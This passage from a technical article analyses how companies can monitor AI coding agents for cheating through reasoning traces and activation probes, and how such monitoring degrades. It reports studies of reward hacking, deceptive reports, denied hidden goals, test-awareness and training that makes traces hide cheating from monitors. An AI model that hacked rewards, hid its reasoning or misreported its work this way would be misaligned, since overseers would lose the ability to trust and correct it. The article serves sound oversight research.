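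The bound is very loose when violations are rare. Suppose the trace contains only the trace reader's flag, and the prompts reveal nothing. The flag provides 0.211 bits, or 0.146 nats, so the bound allows accuracy to rise by 0.54, but it doesn't rise at all. Someone who always guesses "honest" is right on 90% of tasks, and so is someone who follows the flags, because a flagged task is equally likely to be honest or not. Yet the trace reader saves the company 0.27 per task when an investigation costs 1. Accuracy doesn't reflect this saving because false alarms and missed violations lower it equally. The bound is therefore most useful when the trace has no information about Y, since it then shows that the trace can't improve accuracy.

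Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. If the attribute is initially as uncertain as a coin toss, the trace must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 for 90% and 0.919 for 99%. By the same formula, the company would need at least 0.388 bits to be right on 99% of its tasks, but its two channels together provide only 0.278 bits.

A trace can reveal a lot about the output, O, without revealing anything about the attribute:

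$$I(Y; Z \mid X) = I(O; Z \mid X) - I(O; Z \mid Y, X)$$

The first term on the right is the amount of information the trace gives about the output. The trace can help only if this term is positive, but the last term, which covers details of the output unrelated to Y, may cancel it entirely. For example, a trace might show only which of two equally common sorting methods the program uses. If the agent cheats equally often with both, the trace provides one bit of information about the output and none about violations.

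A common argument for reading traces is that they are easier to monitor on tasks that force a model to reason in writing, which Emmons and others showed in 2025, according to Anwar and colleagues. Such a task guarantees that the trace contains information about the output, but not that this information concerns cheating. Even without forced reasoning, an explanation written afterwards would reveal something about the output.

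The equation relies on the assumption that the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output. This holds for the company, which defines a violation by what the program does. It would not hold if the company wanted to know whether the agent cheated deliberately or suspected a test, because two agents could submit identical programs for different reasons. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their framework applies to such properties of the model or its computation.

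### Why real monitors fall short

Anwar and colleagues describe a real monitor as doing two things. It predicts from the trace what the model will output, then judges whether that output has the attribute. The information gap measures errors in the prediction, and the elicitation error measures errors in the judgement. If ε is the average KL divergence between the ideal monitor's probabilities and the real one's, then

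$$\left|\text{Acc}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{real}}\right| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon} \qquad \varepsilon \le \text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error}$$

A monitor has a large information gap if the model reasons in a shorthand that the monitor can't follow. It has a large elicitation error if the monitor follows the reasoning but accepts the model's plausible excuse for returning stored answers. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be larger for current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text.

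A company could reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the agent's traces and outputs. It could reduce the elicitation error by using a stronger monitor, giving it more time to think or improving its instructions. A copy of the agent used as a monitor would have no information gap, because it assigns the agent's outputs the same probabilities that the agent does, but it could still judge those outputs badly.

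Under the same assumption about Y, an ideal reader of the output is always at least as accurate as an ideal reader of the trace:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}_{\text{output}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{trace}} \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; O \mid X, Z)}$$

The difference can be large only if the trace does not determine all of the output and the attribute depends on the undetermined part. For example, a trace may describe a correct recursive algorithm but omit how the code passes a large matrix, which can determine whether the program runs out of stack memory. A plan to return stored answers is easier to catch in the trace than in the code, because it may take one sentence to state and thousands of lines to carry out.

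So if trace monitors are better than output monitors at finding such violations, it is because traces are easier for real monitors to use. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace monitor has a lower average penalty than an output monitor if its advantage in usable information is larger than the sum of the two monitors' shortfalls from the best predictors of their kind.

### Outputs and traces in practice

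*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) supports reading the trace. The study gave reasoning models questions with misleading hints and checked whether they acknowledged the hint's influence. A monitor that read only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledged the influence in its trace, and over 90% for two of the models, GPT-OSS-120B and Step-3.5-Flash. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, the model acknowledged the influence in neither the trace nor the answer. In only 0.5% did it do so in the answer alone, so a monitor that reads the trace would gain very little by also reading the answer.

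These figures cover only cases in which the hint had an effect, so they resemble sensitivities and don't measure the rate of false alarms. The paper also recommends flagging any divergence between a trace and its answer. This would probably cause many false alarms, since an honest answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning behind it.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run text through the same layers several times. Monitors that read only the final answer did much worse than those that read the trace or the whole exchange. In several examples from one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, more passes through the layers led to shorter answers that no longer connected the conclusion to a cue in the prompt, though the trace still did. The instructions had asked for a brief explanation. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so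 they don't show how often this happens.

Both papers used hints or cues, which an answer can easily leave out. A program that returns stored answers has to contain them, so output monitors may catch cheating in code more often than these results suggest, at least when the program is short enough to check.

Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which monitors caught misbehaviour more effectively from reasoning traces than from actions alone. They note that nobody knows how much of this success comes from tasks that require written reasoning and how much from models' habit of writing it down. If the habit weakens, traces should stay useful on tasks that are too hard for the model to do without written reasoning. Traces might therefore become less useful on the easiest tasks first, so a company should measure the trace reader's sensitivity separately for easy and hard tasks.

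Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words, so the only text they produce is the answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares translating the vectors into words with training a probe on the activations as possible substitutes for the missing written reasoning.

### Which activations to read

A language model has separate activations at every layer for each token (a word or part of a word). *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 models. The largest has 62 layers, each with 5,376 numbers per token, so a trace of 2,000 tokens would produce about 670 million numbers. Anyone who builds a probe has to decide which of them to use.

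The best layer to probe is hard to predict. In the four sizes of Gemma 3, Kumar's best probes read layers 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% of the way through the network. When he resampled the data to see how much the best layer would vary, the ranges covered most of the network. Some layers are still clearly worse than others. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which trained probes to detect hallucinations, found that reading the final layer instead of a better one lowered the score by 0.054 to 0.078, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

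The tokens matter at least as much. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common choices:

- The last token has the whole text before it, so its activations may contain a summary.
- Mean pooling averages over all the tokens, which dilutes a signal that appears in only a few.
- Max pooling takes the highest values, which preserves a brief signal but is sensitive to outliers.

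Suppose the company's probe gives each token of a 1,000-token trace a score, and the scores in honest traces are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A violation might raise the scores of ten tokens by 3 each, perhaps where the agent decides to cheat, or it might raise every score by 0.1. If the company sets each threshold to flag 1% of honest traces, it catches the following shares of violations:

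| Effect of the violation | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scores rise by 3 | 8% | 67% |
| All 1,000 scores rise by 0.1 | 80% | 2% |

Neither pooling across tokens nor reading a single token is better in general, which may be why published results disagree. In *Grounding Probes*, mean pooling beat a single position in all 28 combinations of layer and model. The token just before the answer scored only about 0.52, which is expected because the model had not yet read the text the probe was judging. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, and max pooling for social and governance topics.

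A probe trained on one kind of token may not work on another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes on the last token and then used them to score every token. Taking the maximum score was worse in every case than using the last token's score. The paper did not train probes on all the tokens, which might have done better.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight. In its simplest form, the score is

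$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot y_j}}$$

where y_j holds the activations of token j, q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe looks for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that this doesn't require an expensive recalculation for each new token. The top and bottom of the fraction are both running sums, so the monitor only has to add one term to each.

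Pooling can help even though later tokens already contain information from earlier ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that the network compresses and filters this earlier information, so a probe that reads the whole sequence can recover signals that no single position retains. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that averaging the scores of individual tokens also gives a map of scores across the text. A reviewer could use this map to see which passage triggered the alarm.

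### Single layers and the whole grid

A probe can also combine layers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) first combines the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes that cover both tokens and layers are better at detecting sabotage. They trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. All four used six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the network.

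The two simpler kinds of probe read only the last token. They use a separate classifier for each layer, either linear or a small neural network, and average the scores from the classifiers that trained well. The other two read many tokens and layers together. The EFC probe merges the layers at each token, then uses the features' averages and how they vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

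In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task, the four probes had areas under the ROC curve (AUROCs) within 0.05 of each other on all the larger models except Kimi K3. On Kimi K3, the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98, the small neural networks 0.94 and the linear classifiers 0.89. The simpler probes average over several layers, so a probe on one layer might have scored even lower. A company could start with a simple probe and check whether a larger one catches more of its own agent's violations.

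Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probes with text monitors, which are language models that read the agents' actions. For the probes, they inserted a question after each step, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. In BashArena, which has 628 tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

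These small differences became much larger at a low false-alarm rate. When each monitor was allowed to flag 1% of the harmless steps, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in the side-task phase than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same steps on which they measured the results, so performance would probably be somewhat worse on new tasks.

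The text monitors did not see the agents' reasoning or system prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that probes beat monitors that read the agents' reasoning. The hidden instructions may also have affected the activations in ways that helped the probes. The test partly guards against this by counting a flag on any step before the agent began its side task as a false alarm.

### Signals that the text does not contain

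Activations can contain information that is absent from the trace. Anwar and colleagues show that adding them to an ideal trace monitor never lowers its accuracy and raises it by at most

$$\sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T)}$$

where Z_T is the written trace and Z_L the activations. This doesn't mean that a probe alone is better than a trace reader, since the comparison is between reading both and reading only the trace.

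Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a case with eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, then removed the reasoning. A denial could look the same whether it was true or false. The axial probe separated true denials from false ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, but only 0.63 for the worst.

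The researchers kept only the false denials that a trace monitor flagged and the true denials that it did not. The test therefore shows that probes can work when the trace is missing, but it does not show that they catch lies a trace monitor would miss. The researchers also tried a simpler method, asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe.

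### A high AUROC with few violations caught

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested whether agents report their work truthfully under pressure, for example when a tool fails or a notice threatens to remove them from future work. They trained linear probes to detect three kinds of misleading report. In falsification, the agent makes a claim that the record of its actions contradicts. In concealment, it omits an important fact that it knew, and in equivocation, it plays down or evades a problem. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Google's Gemini, but it missed most of the falsified runs at the lowest false-alarm rate:

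| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsified runs caught | All misleading runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The AUROC can still be this high because false-alarm rates this low cover only a small part of the area under the curve. There were only 37 falsified runs, so the first two percentages in the middle column represent 7 and 21 runs. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 10% to 34% and 41% to 71%.

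The false-alarm rates are also less strict than they look, because they apply to single turns and a run had about 16 turns on average. If false alarms fell at random, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The high AUROC suggests the false alarms were concentrated in fewer runs, but a company should measure the rate per run, since that determines how many runs its reviewers have to check.

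Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini's transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's layer 27 activations rather than on Gemini's own. They used the highest token score in each run. GLM computes its activations from the transcript, so they can't contain anything about Gemini that the transcript doesn't. This kind of probe is in effect an inexpensive text reader. It is convenient for a company without access to the agent's internals, but it can't reveal a state that the agent never expressed.

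### Probes that learn the prompt

Researchers often produce examples of deception by telling a model to lie. A probe trained on these examples may learn to recognise the instruction, or the writing style it produces, and still score almost perfectly on similar tests.

Kumar's probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 when the Gemma 3 models answered factual questions under instructions to be truthful or to lie. When he also told the models to write in one of eight styles, such as pirate or formal academic, the average AUROC for the largest model fell to 0.485, about what guessing would give. He then trained new probes on examples in four of the styles, which averaged 0.983 on the other four.

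Narrow training data explains only part of the failure, although Kumar concludes that it was the cause. He also switched from layer 27 to layer 34 for the second experiment, and at layer 34 a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. The varied examples helped, but most of the apparent recovery occurred without them.

Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these examples as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. Kumar says the probes may have detected an intention to deceive, but that his results fit better with probes that recognised the kind of prompt. In either case, a monitor could not use the probes to tell whether an answer was false.

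A company could check its own probe by including test cases where agents are told to cheat but do the work properly, and others where agents cheat without being told to. A probe for violations should flag only the second group. Most of the examples in *Telling FIBS* use a similar precaution, pairing true and false first answers with true and false follow-up answers in all four combinations, so that an earlier lie alone doesn't reveal whether the last answer is false.

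A probe's performance also depends on the type of deception. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe trained on the instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on a different set, in which the model's answers contradicted its estimated beliefs, so it usually ranked deceptive answers as more honest than truthful ones. Training on many kinds of falsehood may reduce this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 28 families of examples, and performance in SHADE-Arena kept improving up to their full training set.

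### What a decodable signal does not prove

A probe that predicts violations reliably may not be measuring anything that causes them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that better predictions from activations are not evidence of a state that causes violations, or of one that only the activations reveal.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes on a model's activations to predict how many tokens it had left to write. On maths problems answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was off by about 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. This shows that the activations contain information about the remaining length, but the study also illustrates how hard it is to show more than that.

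Merzouk and colleagues then steered the model by changing its activations along the direction the probe had learned. Depending on how far and which way they pushed, the average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 normally. Steering can therefore change the length, but the model may not use this direction when nobody interferes. To find out, researchers would have to remove or replace the natural activity along the direction and see whether the length changed. Merzouk and colleagues did not do this or check whether pushing in a random direction would have a similar effect.

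The same ambiguity arises in a different model, Qwen3-4B, where the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind. The estimate may have risen because the model had more work to do, or because the probe had learned to respond to the word itself.

A company can flag violations using a signal that doesn't cause them, just as a doctor can detect an infection from the fever it causes. But if the signal is only a by-product of cheating, a new version of the agent might cheat without producing it. A signal of something the agent needs in order to cheat would be less likely to disappear, but neither a good probe score nor successful steering is enough to show that the company has found one.

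## How a system's response changes what a channel reveals

Suppose the company has read traces and investigated flagged tasks for some months, and the share of tasks that the trace reader flags has fallen from 18% to 12%. The drop could mean that the agent cheats less, or that it cheats as often as before but its traces reveal less about it.

### Two explanations for fewer flags

If p is the violation rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

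$$\text{share of tasks flagged} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

If behaviour changes so that violations fall from 10% to 2.5%, and the trace reader keeps its sensitivity of 0.9 and false-positive rate of 0.1, the share of traces flagged is 0.025 × 0.9 + 0.975 × 0.1 = 0.12. If the signal changes instead, so that violations stay at 10% but sensitivity drops to 0.3, the share is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.12.

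| | Original | Behaviour change | Signal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tasks flagged | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation after a flag | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Probability of a violation after silence | 1.2% | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Missed violations per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 2.5 | 70 |
| Entropy before the reading (bits) | 0.469 | 0.169 | 0.469 |
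| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.211 | 0.060 | 0.019 |

The truth could also be a mixture, such as 5% violations and a sensitivity of 0.5. Or the agent might not have changed, and the trace reader's false-alarm rate might have fallen to 3.3%. Reading more traces wouldn't help the company choose, because all these explanations predict 12%.

Investigating the flagged tasks helps a little. Under signal change, 30 of the 120 flags per 1,000 tasks would be correct and 90 would be false alarms. If the company knew that its false-alarm rate was still exactly 10%, it could infer from the 90 false alarms that there were 900 honest tasks and 100 violations. But about 33 violations per 1,000 tasks, with unchanged sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 9.3%, would produce the same counts. The false-alarm rates in these two cases differ by less than one percentage point, and the company can't know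 the rate that precisely. The missed violations that would distinguish these cases are among the unflagged tasks, which nobody investigates.

The trace reader provides fewer bits of information under either explanation. Under behaviour change this is mostly harmless, because there is less to find out and the reader still removes 36% of the company's uncertainty, compared with 45% originally. Under signal change it removes only 4%.

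Signal change also reverses the ranking of the channels. Suppose the agent's response weakens the action check too, lowering its sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.5. The action check then provides 0.095 bits, five times the trace reader's 0.019. If an investigation costs 1 unit and a missed violation costs 5, the trace reader's value per task falls from 0.27 to 0.03, while the action check's falls only from 0.195 to 0.155. A company that relied on its old table would keep paying for the less valuable channel.

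### When the rule changes the data

Perdomo and colleagues gave this kind of problem a general form in 2020 and called it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shift in the data caused by deploying a predictive model. For example, a prediction of the fastest route can become wrong because many drivers follow it and fill the road. The survey distinguishes the subject from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good when people aim at it. Researchers in the field look for algorithms that work well on the data their own models produce.

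Let θ be the rule that the company uses, such as "investigate every flagged task", and let D(θ) be the distribution of states and readings while that rule is in force. D(θ) can reflect behaviour change, signal change or both. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss from applying the rule to a task z, there are two ways to define a good rule:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right] \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

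A stable rule has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so a company that refits its rule to fresh data will keep it. The best rule has the lowest loss when the company measures each rule on the data that rule produces. The two can differ because refitting treats the current data as fixed.

Suppose violations occur on 10% of tasks when the company investigates nothing and on 2.5% when it investigates every flag, and the trace reader's rates don't change.

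| | Cost if violations are at 10% | Cost if violations are at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate nothing | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Investigate every flag | 0.23 | 0.1325 |

A company that investigates nothing sees the first column and decides to investigate. Violations then fall to 2.5%. A flag now means only a 19% chance of a violation, just below the 20% that justifies an investigation, so at the next refit the company decides to stop. Violations return to 10%, and the cycle repeats. The company's costs alternate between 0.50 and 0.1325, for an average of 0.316. It would do much better to keep investigating every flag, even though its data would always suggest that stopping could save a little.

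A stable rule lies between these two. If the violation rate falls linearly with the share of flags the company investigates, then investigating a random 97% of flags keeps the violation rate at 2.7%. At that rate, a flagged task has exactly a 20% chance of being a violation, so the company has no reason to change its rule. This rule costs 0.135 per task, slightly more than the 0.1325 for investigating every flag, so it is not the best one.

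Repeated refitting can converge instead of cycling. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that refitting converges quickly to a single stable rule if a quantity ρ is below 1. ρ is larger when the data respond more strongly to a change of rule. The result also requires a loss that makes the best-fitting rule shift gradually as the data shift. The company's choice of whether to investigate doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny change in the probability can reverse it.

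A more recent result by Farina and Perdomo, which the same paper describes, doesn't need ρ to be small. It applies to any updating method whose average loss approaches that of the best single rule in hindsight. If the company picks at random among all the rules it has used, the mixture is approximately stable however the data change in response, but it may have a higher loss than the best rule.

All of this assumes the company can measure its losses, including the violations it missed. Experimenters can because they build the tasks and can check every output.

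### Training with a trace monitor in the reward

Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which makes the outputs that earn rewards more likely. They used three environments, each with a deliberate flaw in the marking:

- In the Python environment, a program had to pass two visible tests, and a third, hidden test showed whether it solved the general problem.
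- In the maths environment, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In the Lean environment, the model translated theorems into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It earned the reward for any statement that compiled, even one that had nothing to do with the theorem.

A second Qwen model read each prompt and trace and judged whether the solution was genuine. The researchers compared four rewards. The simplest paid only for passing the flawed marking. Another also paid for the monitor's approval. The remaining two kept both of these payments and added either a bonus for traces that were informative about the output or a bonus for traces that led the monitor to the correct verdict. The last bonus requires knowing the true state, so it served as a benchmark. By the end of training, the results were:

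| Reward | Python: cheating / monitor accuracy | Maths: cheating / monitor accuracy | Lean: cheating / monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96% / 92% | 99% / 32% | 85% / 16% |
| Task and monitor's approval | 72% / 28% | 97% / 6% | 98% / 0.8% |
| With bonus for informative traces | 12% / 89% | 1% / 94% | 26% / 51% |
| With bonus for correct verdicts | 5% / 94% | 0.7% / 94% | 6% / 81% |

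Rewarding the model for the monitor's approval made the monitor much less accurate in all three environments. On the Python tasks, the model cheated less for about the first 400 training steps, then went back to cheating with traces that passed the monitor. The company's two explanations for a fall in flags can therefore both be right, at different stages of training.

Accuracy is an awkward measure here because it depends on how often the model cheats as well as on what its traces reveal. But the accuracy and the cheating rate together put limits on the monitor's sensitivity. On the Python tasks with the task reward alone, the monitor must have caught about 92% of the cheating, because there was too little honest work to account for its accuracy otherwise. With the approval reward, it can have caught at most 40%, even if every correct verdict concerned a cheating program. The loss of signal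 was therefore real and large. The upper limit was 7% in the maths environment and below 1% in the Lean environment.

The maths and Lean results with the task reward alone are harder to interpret, because a monitor that had always missed most violations would also become less accurate as violations became more common. Anwar and colleagues report that the monitor's accuracy fell sharply during training even though the reward did not depend on the model's traces. When they repeated the Lean experiment with another model, Gemma-4-12B, accuracy fell from 73% to 17% while cheating rose from 6% to 83%. These figures imply that the monitor caught at most about a fifth of violations at the end, but they don't show how many it would have caught at the start. The researchers also read the traces and found genuine-looking reasoning followed by an output that exploited the flaw, which is better evidence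 of a change. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) also cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which training on outputs alone made traces less revealing, including on tasks outside the training.

A trace that reads well is little reassurance that monitoring works. Anwar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to score the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how fully they included the steps to the answer. Legibility was above 3.9 under every reward they scored. On the maths problems, adding the approval reward raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3, while the monitor's accuracy fell from 32% to 6%.

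### A reward for informative traces

The bonus for informative traces uses the fact that the model answers each prompt 16 times during training. It compares the probability of an output given its own trace with the average probability of that output given each of the 16 traces:

$$\log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

Here x is the prompt, o is an output, z is a trace, and π is the probability the model assigns. The average of this difference is a lower bound on the mutual information between trace and output, so the method requires no labeled violations. A trace can be informative about the output without revealing cheating, but in these experiments the bonus greatly reduced cheating.

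It is less clear how well the bonus preserved the signal. The model still cheated 12% of the time on the Python tasks, so a monitor that approved everything would have been about 88% accurate, almost the same as the real monitor's 89%. In the Lean environment, approving everything would have been about 74% accurate, well above the real monitor's 51%. These accuracies can't show whether the monitor would have caught the remaining violations. The drop in cheating is indirect evidence that it could, because a model has less to gain from a violation that its trace will reveal. The bonus may also have discouraged some shortcuts directly. If the model gives the same negative number whatever its trace contains, the two terms in the formula are equal and it earns no bonus.

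The information estimate also does not track what the monitor can detect. Anwar and colleagues state that the estimate fell further in all three environments when they added the approval reward, but their final averages show this only for maths. On the Python tasks, the monitor was far less accurate with the approval reward than with the task reward, yet the estimate was higher (0.004 versus 0.002).

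A model could also raise the estimate without making its traces more useful. To test this, the researchers trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, for 500 steps on difficult science questions. They used an ordinary prompt and two prompts that told the model about the bonus, one of which also explained how to exploit it. A judge model found deliberate exploitation in 0.1% of samples with the ordinary prompt and about 1% with the other two. But the share of traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55% with one of the bonus prompts and to 26% with the other.

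The information estimates were 0.051 with the ordinary prompt and 0.064 and 0.058 with the informed ones. Anwar and colleagues see no meaningful difference, but I don't think the numbers are so reassuring. Training without the bonus gave 0.039, so the larger increase was about as big as the effect of the bonus. That increase could still be noise, and deliberate exploitation remained rare.

In a fourth environment, the bonus worked less well. The model had to solve simple equations while leading the monitor to expect a wrong answer, so honest work could not earn the full reward. With the original monitor instructions and the bonus, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the 7-billion-parameter model's traces. Changing the instructions restored almost all of the monitor's accuracy. One run of a smaller model produced that model's highest information estimate, but the monitor could not follow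 the traces and the model did badly on the equations. The formula measures what the model can recover from its own trace, which may be more than the monitor can use.

The researchers set up these experiments to make cheating likely. They gave the Python model examples of test-hacking before the main training and used a maths prompt that hinted at the negative answers. The experiments therefore show what training pressure can do to a channel, but not how often ordinary training has that effect.

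### Honest behaviour or a weaker signal

Baker and colleagues (2025) had already studied putting a trace monitor in the reward. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, this can suppress the visible evidence of a behaviour faster than the behaviour itself. Training against a monitor doesn't always do this. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models with deception probes in the reward and found that some training conditions produced honest behaviour, while others produced violations that the probes missed.

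The outcome depended on the strength of the detector, the size of the penalty for a suspicious score and the size of the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Violations and missed detections were common when the KL penalty was low. Zhou and Tao say that honesty appeared when both penalties were high enough, whereas *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) says that raising either one enough prevents the problem. The difference matters because developers can usually accept a larger detector penalty more easily than a tight limit on how much the model may learn.

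Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B with a low KL penalty, a setting in which Taufeeque and colleagues had found frequent cheating. Each Python task had one visible test and two hidden ones, and an output counted as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. They added three monitors to the reward, each in separate runs. One was an activation probe. The other two measured how early the model settled on its final answer, since a model that returns a stored answer can do so almost at once. To measure this, they cut off the trace partway, had the model answer immediately four times, and counted how often its answer matched the final one. One monitor did this at five points in the trace, and the other did it at one point, a quarter of the way through.

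All three monitors had passed a test on earlier outputs, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.78. Zhou and Tao then trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed:

| Monitor in the reward | Median early-answer score at the end | Cheating outputs in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% (one run) |
| Activation probe | 1 in every run | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early answer, five points | 0 in every run | 16%, 94%, 88% |
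| Early answer, one point | 0 in every run | 93%, 13%, 9% |

All six models trained on an early-answer score ended with a median of zero, the least suspicious value. Only the hidden tests showed that three of them cheated on 9% to 16% of tasks and the other three on 88% to 94%. The average scores were no better as a guide than the medians. With the single-point monitor, the model that cheated most averaged 0.02, while the other two averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

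The runs with less cheating also contained more honest work. Of the programs that passed the visible test, 70% to 79% also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in any run where cheating took over. So the models in the runs with less cheating were not just failing more often. The experiment shows that the same low score can accompany either outcome, but three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each will occur.

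The low scores were also easy to reach. The reward penalised an output only if its early-answer score was above the average of eight attempts at the same task. This always pushed the model towards later answers, whether or not they were honest.

The activation probe failed for a different reason. Its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, before training could have changed much. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the program, but during training they read it after an added question and answer about truthfulness, where it had no useful range. Because the probe never worked at that position, its low score was not evidence of a change in either the behaviour or the signal. A company that sees a sudden drop in flags should rule out this kind of mistake before it concludes anything about its agent.

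### A detector that only helps with labelling

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested a less direct use of a detector. They began with about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response to one request. A linear probe scored both responses. A simulated expert, which preferred the truth, judged the responses the probe flagged, and a simulated cheap labeller, which preferred a convincing lie, judged the rest. A deceptive response therefore had about a 73% chance of beating the truthful one if the probe missed it and a 12% chance if the probe flagged it. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained the final model to score well with that reward model, so the probe's score never entered the final model's reward directly.

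With the probe's sensitivity set to 99%, undetected deception fell as model size increased, from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. To make the sizes comparable, each model's KL divergence from its starting model was held near a fixed target.

Even the better figure, 14%, implies that the signal changed. If the probe still caught 99% of lies, at most 1% of responses could be both deceptive and undetected, even if every response was a lie. With 14% undetected, the probe caught at most 86% of the deceptive responses, and with 34%, at most 66%. Some of the apparent misses may be errors by GPT-4o, which judged whether responses were deceptive, but it would have had to make many errors to account for the whole change. The rest probably occurred because the labelling rewarded the kinds of lie that the probe missed, which made them more common in the final model. The probe's overall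 sensitivity can fall this way even if it recognises each kind of lie as well as before.

Retraining the probe on the final model's activations left the rates of undetected deception about the same. This suggests that the original probe had not simply gone out of date.

Separately, when the researchers trained the probe on other kinds of deception and then used it on the main examples, the mismatch between data sets raised its false-alarm rate to impractical levels. This could be confusing in practice because, under the company's formula for the flag rate, a rise in false alarms can hide a fall in sensitivity.

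### Responses within a single task

A model can also respond to signs of a test without further training. In the OpenAI study that Exame reported, models mentioned suspecting an evaluation much more often on one test than in real use. If suspicion changes behaviour, a difference like this can distort the company's prior.

Suppose the company's agent suspects a test on 70% of test tasks and 10% of real ones. It cheats 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 11% of the time otherwise. It therefore cheats on 10% of real tasks (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 11%) but only 4% of test tasks (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11%). A company that took its prior from the tests would underestimate the rate of cheating on real tasks by more than half.

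The company could discard the tests on which the agent mentions its suspicion, but how well this corrects the violation rate depends on how reliably the agent does so. If it always mentioned its suspicion, the remaining tests would give a violation rate of 11%, close to the true figure. If it mentioned only half of its suspicions, it would have recognised more than half of the remaining tests, and their violation rate would be 5.6%. If a later version mentioned tests less often, the company could not tell from that alone whether the agent suspected them less or wrote its suspicions down less, which is the same ambiguity as with the trace reader's flags.

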